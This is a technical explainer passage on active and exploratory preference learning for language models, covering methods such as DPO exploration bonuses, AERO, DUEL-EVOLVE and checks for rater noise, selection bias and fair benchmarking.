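Most of these bonuses build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a closeness penalty and rearranges it to give the reward:

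$$r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out when we compare two responses. The policy's probabilities therefore imply a utility gap for every pair, and DPO adjusts these probabilities until the gaps fit the raters' verdicts. If β is 0.1 and the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write one response but equally likely to write another, the implied gap is 0.23.

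Ordinary online DPO explores only through randomness in the policy. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) was designed to find rare but excellent responses sooner. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) describes XPO as adding a term to the DPO objective that favours potentially high-reward responses unlike those in the existing data.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that such bonuses usually depend on an average over the policy's own responses, which is hard to estimate from a limited history of comparisons. After a type of response loses a few comparisons, the policy may stop producing it before anyone has tested it properly, like the robot that stopped trying slow handovers.

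Their method, DEPO, bases its bonus on the comparisons collected so far. It calculates the same uncertainty width as in the film example, using features from a fixed copy of the language model. For each response, it averages the model's internal representation over the text and compresses the result to 512 numbers. The matrix V then has only about 262,000 entries, however large the language model is.

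DEPO scales the bonus so that a pair with the median width gets about 0.02 and one with three times that width gets about 0.06. Adding 0.06 to a utility gap of zero raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to 51.5%. To save computing time, the practical version applies the bonus to responses from earlier comparisons instead of generating new ones. It therefore seems better suited to keeping neglected types of response in use than to discovering new types.

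Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with DPO, XPO and POPO, a method designed to reduce the effect of saturation on the regret bound. Each method had three rounds of training, with a reward model or, for code, test results providing the labels. These are some of the final scores:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Medium-difficulty coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1% | 72.5% | 14.5% |
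| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 15.2% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 18.8% |

AlpacaEval 2 tests general instruction-following with a different judge from the one used in training. DEPO leads in all three columns, but most of its advantages over POPO are small. On held-out prompts, the difference is 0.9 points, and each result has a reported uncertainty of about half a point.

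The weight on the bonus matters more than the choice between these bonuses. DEPO's win rate on held-out prompts fell to 72.2% with a tenth of the recommended weight and to 72.4% with twice the recommended weight. Both are slightly below plain DPO's win rate, so a badly chosen weight can cancel out the benefit of the bonus.

The researchers also found that taking both responses from the current policy gave a higher average reward than taking one from the previous policy and one from the original model. They suggest that the second approach produces too many easy comparisons. The theory of greedy sampling relies on a similar pairing with the reference model, so a design with good theoretical guarantees may be inefficient in practice.

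Asghari and colleagues tried several online methods without a reward model, and none was competitive with their own method. Bonuses built on DPO may therefore be at a disadvantage, although neither paper directly compares them with using an ensemble to select pairs.

### Choosing which prompts need a paid label

A learner can also save labels by skipping prompts on which it is already confident. Ji and colleagues applied their uncertainty threshold to language models in a method called ADPO, which asks a rater about uncertain pairs and uses the policy's prediction as the label for the rest. They report that ADPO matched DPO with about half the labels.

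AERO, the method that Singhal and colleagues propose, makes this decision by letting the reward models in an ensemble vote. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the response it rates highest. If $v_j$ is the share of votes for response j, the disagreement is the vote entropy:

$$-\sum_j v_j \ln v_j$$

The score is zero if all the models choose the same response. In the earlier table, four models vote for A and one for C, which gives 0.50. If five models split their votes two, two and one, the score is 1.05.

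AERO divides each batch of prompts into two groups at the point that most clearly separates high scores from low ones. If five prompts score 0, 0, 0.50, 1.05 and 1.33, the best division puts the last two in the high group, so a rater labels those and the ensemble labels the other three. The threshold adapts to each batch, so the developer doesn't have to set it. But the method divides every batch unless all the scores are equal, so a rater will label some prompts even when the ensemble is fairly sure about all of them, and the ensemble will label some even when it is unsure about all of them.

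For a prompt that goes to a rater, AERO picks the first response by Thompson sampling. The second response is the one whose utility gap from the first varies most across an ensemble of reward models. For other prompts, AERO picks the pair the ensemble is most confident about and uses the average prediction as the label. It uses these labels to train the policy but not the reward models, because training the reward models on their own predictions would make them more confident without any new evidence.

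AERO also calculates the uncertainty of each model's prediction separately and drops a pair if the average is above 0.6, on a scale where an even chance scores 0.69. The paraphrases from the earlier example score 0.69 and are dropped, while the pair with predictions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.40 and stays. One flaw is that this filter would also drop a pair with predictions of 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, which scores 0.63, even though the predictions favor different responses.

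Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with online DPO, with a bonus method called COPO, and with SEA, an earlier method that also uses Thompson sampling with an ensemble and some artificial labels. The table gives final AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for the length of the responses, and the number of paid labels:

| Method | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
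| Online DPO | 12.9% (64,000 labels) | 8.8% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| COPO | 12.5% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2% (45,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3% (31,500) | 11.7% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

On the two Llama models, AERO did about as well as SEA with a third to two-fifths fewer labels. On Qwen it did better with 30% fewer. Both beat COPO, the bonus method, on every model, though only slightly on the smaller Llama. This is some evidence for choosing pairs with an ensemble, but the researchers had to adapt COPO to their setting, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They also ran the experiment on the largest model only once.

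To check whether the choice of prompts mattered, they tested a version that sent the same proportion of prompts to the rater but picked them at random. AERO's win rate, averaged over three runs, was higher at every number of labels where they could compare the two. Removing the filter for close calls made only a small difference.

However, the rater was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same comparison. Real raters sometimes contradict one another, so filtering out close calls might matter more with them. Noisy labels could also make the ensemble less accurate, which would add errors to the labels it produces for the other prompts.

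### Duels while answering a question

A system can also use duels to improve the answer to a single question, without training the model at all. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL-EVOLVE*, use one language model both to write answers and to judge which of two answers is better. Their method starts with a pool of answers to the question and repeats three steps:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry utility to each answer from the duels so far, with an estimate of its uncertainty.
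2. Draw a plausible utility for each answer, as in Thompson sampling, and have the model judge duels between those that come out on top. The model judges each pair twice with the order reversed, and the method discards the result if the two verdicts conflict.
3. Choose some promising answers and some new ones with uncertain utilities, show them to the model with their estimated utilities, and ask it to write better answers.

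The method drops answers from further duels once they are very unlikely to be the best. When the budget runs out, it returns the answer with the highest estimated utility. Because each round adds new answers, the method isn't limited to the original candidates, unlike a rule that only selects pairs.

Karlekar and colleagues tested the method on 150 multiple-choice maths problems with a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten rounds and eventually reached 94%, 22 percentage points above the best alternative. On 99 programming problems with a larger Gemma model, the method solved 37%, over 12 percentage points more than the other two methods that repeatedly revise their answers. For the programming problems, it also had access to a few public tests per problem, so it didn't rely only on the model's own judgments.

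These gains take a lot of computing. The maths experiment produced 12 new answers per round for 150 rounds, or 1,800 per question, plus the judgments. Most of the improvement came in the first ten rounds, which needed about 120 new answers, so a developer could stop much earlier.

The method also depends on the model being better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. If the model prefers confident answers to correct ones, more duels will increase confidence in the wrong choice. Karlekar and colleagues expect this to be a greater problem for tasks such as summarisation and creative writing, where quality is subjective. Their benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so they don't cover these tasks.

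If the user makes the choices instead, the system avoids the model's biases but can ask only a few questions. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses among 400 descriptions of how an assistant should behave, such as a strict tutor or a creative collaborator. In each of ten rounds, the user compares a response written under the current favourite description with one written under a challenger.

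The ID-TAP rule picks the challenger with the lowest ratio of squared utility gap to expected information. Suppose one challenger's utility is 1 below the favourite's and comparing them would provide 0.2 units of information, while another's is 0.5 below and would provide 0.1. The ratios are 5 and 2.5, so the rule picks the second challenger, even though it would provide half as much information. Infomax ignores the utility gap and would be more likely to show the user a poor response.

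Across seven sets of tasks, the final responses beat ones written without a chosen description 83.6% of the time on average, compared with 79.3% for Double Thompson Sampling. The users were simulated by a language model that could see an example of the desired response, so real users might be less consistent. Despite Infomax's defeat in 2024, Mao and colleagues' results suggest that seeking information can work better than Double Thompson Sampling when the rule also considers how good the challenger is likely to be.

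## Checking whether the exploration is working

A learner that chooses its own comparisons also determines what evidence the developer sees. Suppose that 80% of the pairs in ordinary use are easy, and the reward model picks the winner in 90% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones. Its accuracy in ordinary use is 84%. If the learner chooses hard pairs for 80% of its comparisons, the model's accuracy on the collected labels is only 66%.

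Selection can also hide mistakes. If every reward model in an ensemble is confident and wrong about medical questions, the learner never collects preferences on them, so its records contain none of these errors. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) warns that actively chosen samples aren't suitable for evaluation because they can make performance look better or worse than it is.

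### Setting aside random comparisons

If the learner picks pairs at random with known probabilities, a developer can correct the bias by giving more weight to the kinds of pair the learner rarely picks, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) describes. In the example, easy pairs make up 20% of the labels instead of 80%, so each easy pair gets a weight of 4 and each hard pair gets a weight of 1/4. This brings the estimate back to 84%, but 1,000 weighted labels are only about as precise as 430 random ones. Weighting doesn't work if the learner always picks the pair with the largest variance, because the other pairs have no chance of being picked.

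*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) finds that this bias can help large models, such as neural networks, generalise from little data. A developer can therefore train on the chosen labels without correcting for the bias, but should evaluate the result on randomly chosen pairs kept out of training.

To check whether a new policy is better than the old one, raters can compare the two policies' responses to random prompts. If the new policy's true win rate is 0.5 + Δ, the number of comparisons needed is about

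$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and 0.25 is the variance of a single evenly matched duel.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Share of 5,000 labels | Share of 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 4% | 1% |
| 55% | 784 | 16% | 4% |
| 52% | 4,900 | 98% | 25% |

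The developer should therefore fix the number of random comparisons, not their share. A separate check for each language or group of users needs its own 784 comparisons. Repeated checks also cause false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, ten independent checks at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### Settling too early

A working learner spends most of its duels on the best option, so one option's dominance is a warning sign only if the neglected options could still be better. An option that has won two of eight duels against the favourite could have a true win rate anywhere from about 7% to 59%, so a learner that has already dropped it probably did so too soon. In a language model, the warning sign may be that nearly all responses share the same opening, length or format.

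To check whether exploration has missed a better option, the developer can run a fixed batch of duels between the favourite and each neglected rival. About 200 duels per rival will usually reveal one that wins 60% of the time. For a language model, the rivals can be responses from the reference model in styles that the policy has stopped using. The developer can also repeat the learning run with a different random seed. If the two runs settle on clearly different options, at least one of them hasn't found the best option.

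If a rival wins, the developer can widen the confidence margins or require a minimum number of duels before the learner drops an option. When training a language model, the developer may need to strengthen the penalty for moving away from the reference model, or include some candidates from the reference model in every round.

### An ensemble that agrees by mistake

Reward models trained in similar ways can make the same wrong prediction. The sign of this is low disagreement on almost every pair, including kinds of pairs with few labels.

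The random comparisons can show whether the ensemble is overconfident. Suppose the models agree closely on 200 of these pairs and give the likely winner an average chance of 90%. The predicted winner should then win about 180 times, give or take four. If it wins only 160 times, the ensemble is overconfident. Counting wrong predictions without considering the predicted chances would be misleading, since no model can predict the verdict on two equally good responses.

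To keep the models different, Singhal and colleagues penalise each one for moving away from its own random starting weights. Training each model on a different random subset of the labels can also help. Neither method fixes an error caused by the inputs the models share, such as a missing feature. In that case, at least one model needs different inputs.

### Pairs that are too similar

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second. If the robot chooses questions to split the possibilities in half, it might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would be very informative, but people can't see the difference.

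Volume removal is a popular rule meant to eliminate as many possible utility functions as it can with each answer. Two identical trajectories provably get its highest possible score, because the score depends only on how even the predicted odds are. Expected information gain gives such a pair a score of zero.

The researchers then tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants judged simulated driving and throwing, and twelve judged a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions in random order, half from each rule, and rated how easy each choice was. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that participants couldn't tell apart. In the two simulated tasks, participants also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from information gain.

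Informative questions are therefore not always harder to answer, but easy questions are not always enough. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that a learner has to observe some close decisions to identify a person's preferences exactly. If the robot only asks about 2 and 8 metres per second, it can't find out whether the person's ideal speed is 5 or 6.

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) points out that a pair of options with similar features may teach the learner little, even if both are good and people can tell them apart. A batch can also repeat the same question many times, because the learner picks every pair before it sees any answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that most methods don't coordinate the questions in a batch.

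A developer can test for these problems by measuring how much the options in each pair differ and asking raters whether they can see a difference. The developer can fix them by grouping similar pairs and asking about only one from each group, and by letting raters answer "about equal". In Bıyık and colleagues' model of that answer, with their threshold of 1, a rater picks it 46% of the time when the two utilities are equal and 22% when they differ by 2. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they had this choice.

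Bıyık and colleagues also give a stopping rule, under which the robot stops asking when no question's expected information exceeds the burden of answering it. If that burden is equivalent to 0.10 bits and the best question is expected to provide 0.08 bits, the robot should stop.

### Telling raters what to look at

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) makes questions easier to answer by explaining them. In one example, a person demonstrates how to carry a mug of coffee but gives little attention to how close it passes to someone. The robot detects that the demonstrations taught it little about this distance, shows two trajectories that differ in it, and asks the person to focus on it.

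In simulations, targeting questions at poorly taught features beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, targeted questions and explanations each significantly improved how well the robot learned the reward, and combining them helped more.

The explanation also changes how the robot interprets the answer, because its model assumes the person ignores every other feature. If someone picks a trajectory because the mug stays level, the robot will wrongly attribute the choice to distance. A developer who uses explanations should check some answers against unexplained comparisons.

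### Noise, fatigue and real disagreement

Raters often disagree even on well-run projects. Kaufmann and colleagues cite studies in which researchers comparing summaries agreed about 73% of the time, and screened labellers agreed at about the same rate on another task. If two raters independently give the usual answer with the same probability, 73% agreement means that probability is about 84%.

Random answers pull observed win rates toward 50%. If a rater answers 10% of questions at random, a true win rate of 55% appears as 54.5%, and detecting the preference takes about 970 comparisons instead of 784. If fatigue raises the random share to half, detecting it takes more than 3,100 comparisons.

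A simple test is to repeat some pairs later in the session with the order reversed. If a rater's answers become less consistent over time, fatigue is the likely cause, and shorter sessions should help. A rater who keeps picking whichever option comes first has an order bias, which random ordering can balance out. If each rater is consistent but raters disagree with one another, they probably have different preferences. A separate model for each group of similar raters may then be better than an average model that fits none of them well.

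Discarding uncertain labels is a less reliable remedy. One study that Kaufmann and colleagues review found that it generally didn't improve the reward model. Most raters also share some errors, so those errors don't show up as disagreement. For example, people tend to favour confident text over accurate text because accuracy is harder to check. Experts who can look up the facts can test for such errors by judging a sample of the same pairs.

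### Cycles and changing preferences

If preferences form a cycle, a Bradley-Terry model will keep mispredicting the same pairs, however many labels it gets. But a cycle in the raw results is weak evidence of a real one. If three options are equally good and each pair duels once, the results will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Even with about 196 duels per pair, a real cycle in which each option beats the next 60% of the time will produce three significant results only about half the time.

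If the cycle is real, the developer should first check whether it comes from groups of raters with different but consistent preferences. If the cycle has another source, the learner needs a method that doesn't assume utilities, such as one that looks for a Copeland winner or predicts each pair's win rate directly.

Preferences can also drift, and the sign is that the model predicts new verdicts less accurately than it used to. The developer can test for drift by repeating old pairs, but detecting a fall in one pair's win rate from 60% to 50% takes about 380 duels in each period. Some of the repeats should go to new raters. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people may form their preferences while answering, so the questions may have changed the original raters' preferences. If new raters give the same answers the original raters first gave, the wider population's preferences probably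 haven't changed.

The usual remedy is to give old verdicts less weight or drop them after a set time. This makes small edges harder to find. If the learner keeps only the latest 1,000 duels for a pair, it can't reliably detect an edge smaller than about 0.044.

### Delayed and false verdicts

When verdicts arrive late, a learner may keep choosing the same pair because it hasn't received the first result. The developer can detect this by counting the pending duels for each pair. False verdicts are harder to spot, but the developer can estimate how common they are by mixing in pairs with known answers or having trusted raters repeat a random sample.

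*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) proposes RCDP-UCB, an algorithm that handles both problems when utility is linear in d features. It compares the current favourite with an optimistic challenger. As soon as it chooses a pair, it reduces the uncertainty width for similar pairs, without waiting for the verdict, so it doesn't keep repeating the same comparison.

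The algorithm also limits the influence of any single verdict. A duel gets a weight of

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\alpha}{w}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{C + D}$$

where w is the pair's uncertainty width, C is the number of false verdicts, and D measures the delay. With 10 features, 25 false verdicts and a D of 100, α is about 0.025, so a duel with a width of 0.5 counts as a twentieth of a duel. The weight doesn't depend on who won. RCDP-UCB therefore doesn't identify false verdicts, but reduces the weight of those that could do the most damage.

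Its regret grows at most in proportion to d(√T + C + D), ignoring logarithmic factors. D is the average delay in rounds if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. In the example, the bound over 10,000 rounds rises from 1,000 to 2,250, ignoring constants. Running the algorithm doesn't require knowing which kind of delay will occur, but setting α requires estimates of C and D.

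The guarantee is useful only if false verdicts are rare. If 5% of verdicts are false, C is 500 after 10,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T, so the average regret per round never falls to zero. Oh also proves that no algorithm can avoid regret proportional to dC in the worst case, so a developer who keeps getting false verdicts has to find their source.

In simulations with ten options, averaged over ten runs, RCDP-UCB had lower regret than earlier algorithms, including MaxInP and CoLSTIM. These tests set α from the true amounts of corruption and delay, which a real service wouldn't know. According to Oh, careless settings could also lead the algorithm to treat real feedback from a minority of users as corruption.

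### A fair test of an exploration method

A comparison between methods should give each the same number of labels, prompts and candidate responses. It needs a passive baseline that compares random pairs and a greedy baseline that uses the reward model without its uncertainty. If a new method beats the passive baseline but not the greedy one, its uncertainty estimate may be adding nothing.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, show why a random baseline matters. They trained language models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, choosing pairs either at random or with an active rule. With the same number of labels, the active rule gave no consistent improvement in win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle.

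The price of labels determines whether that extra time is worthwhile. If a random cycle costs $1 in computing and $32 in labels, an active one costs about $52. The active method then saves money only if it reaches the same result in less than 63% as many cycles.

The study also shows that win rate alone can be misleading. With a weak reward model as the judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 percentage points. A fair test should therefore include a measure that doesn't depend on the training judge.

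Several random seeds are essential because one failed run can change the conclusion. When Oh and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma to be harmless, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average in one setting, with a standard deviation of 15.9. One run that lost 28 points and two that lost almost nothing would give about the same mean and standard deviation. The active rule avoided these collapses, which may be a reason to use it with fragile models. Even a few seeds give limited evidence. AERO beat its random-routing version in all three paired runs, but this would happen an eighth of the time if the two were equally good.

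The negative result applies to one active rule, which picks prompts with varied responses and then the pair with the largest utility gap implied by the policy. This favours pairs whose winner the policy already predicts confidently, so the study provides little evidence about choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement. Zhao and Jun (2026) report in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that two algorithms designed specifically for comparisons needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets. Kaufmann and colleagues find that uncertainty-based selection often, but not always, beats random selection.

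Simulated raters make it practical to run many seeds, but they don't get tired or misread a question. The final test should therefore use real people, even though nobody knows their true utilities. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) shows how. Ten participants each answered 20 questions of two types, and the researchers learned a separate reward from the answers to each type. The participants then compared the behaviour that each reward produced in ten test environments. A developer can compare two exploration methods in the same way, using new tasks and not telling the raters which method produced which result.
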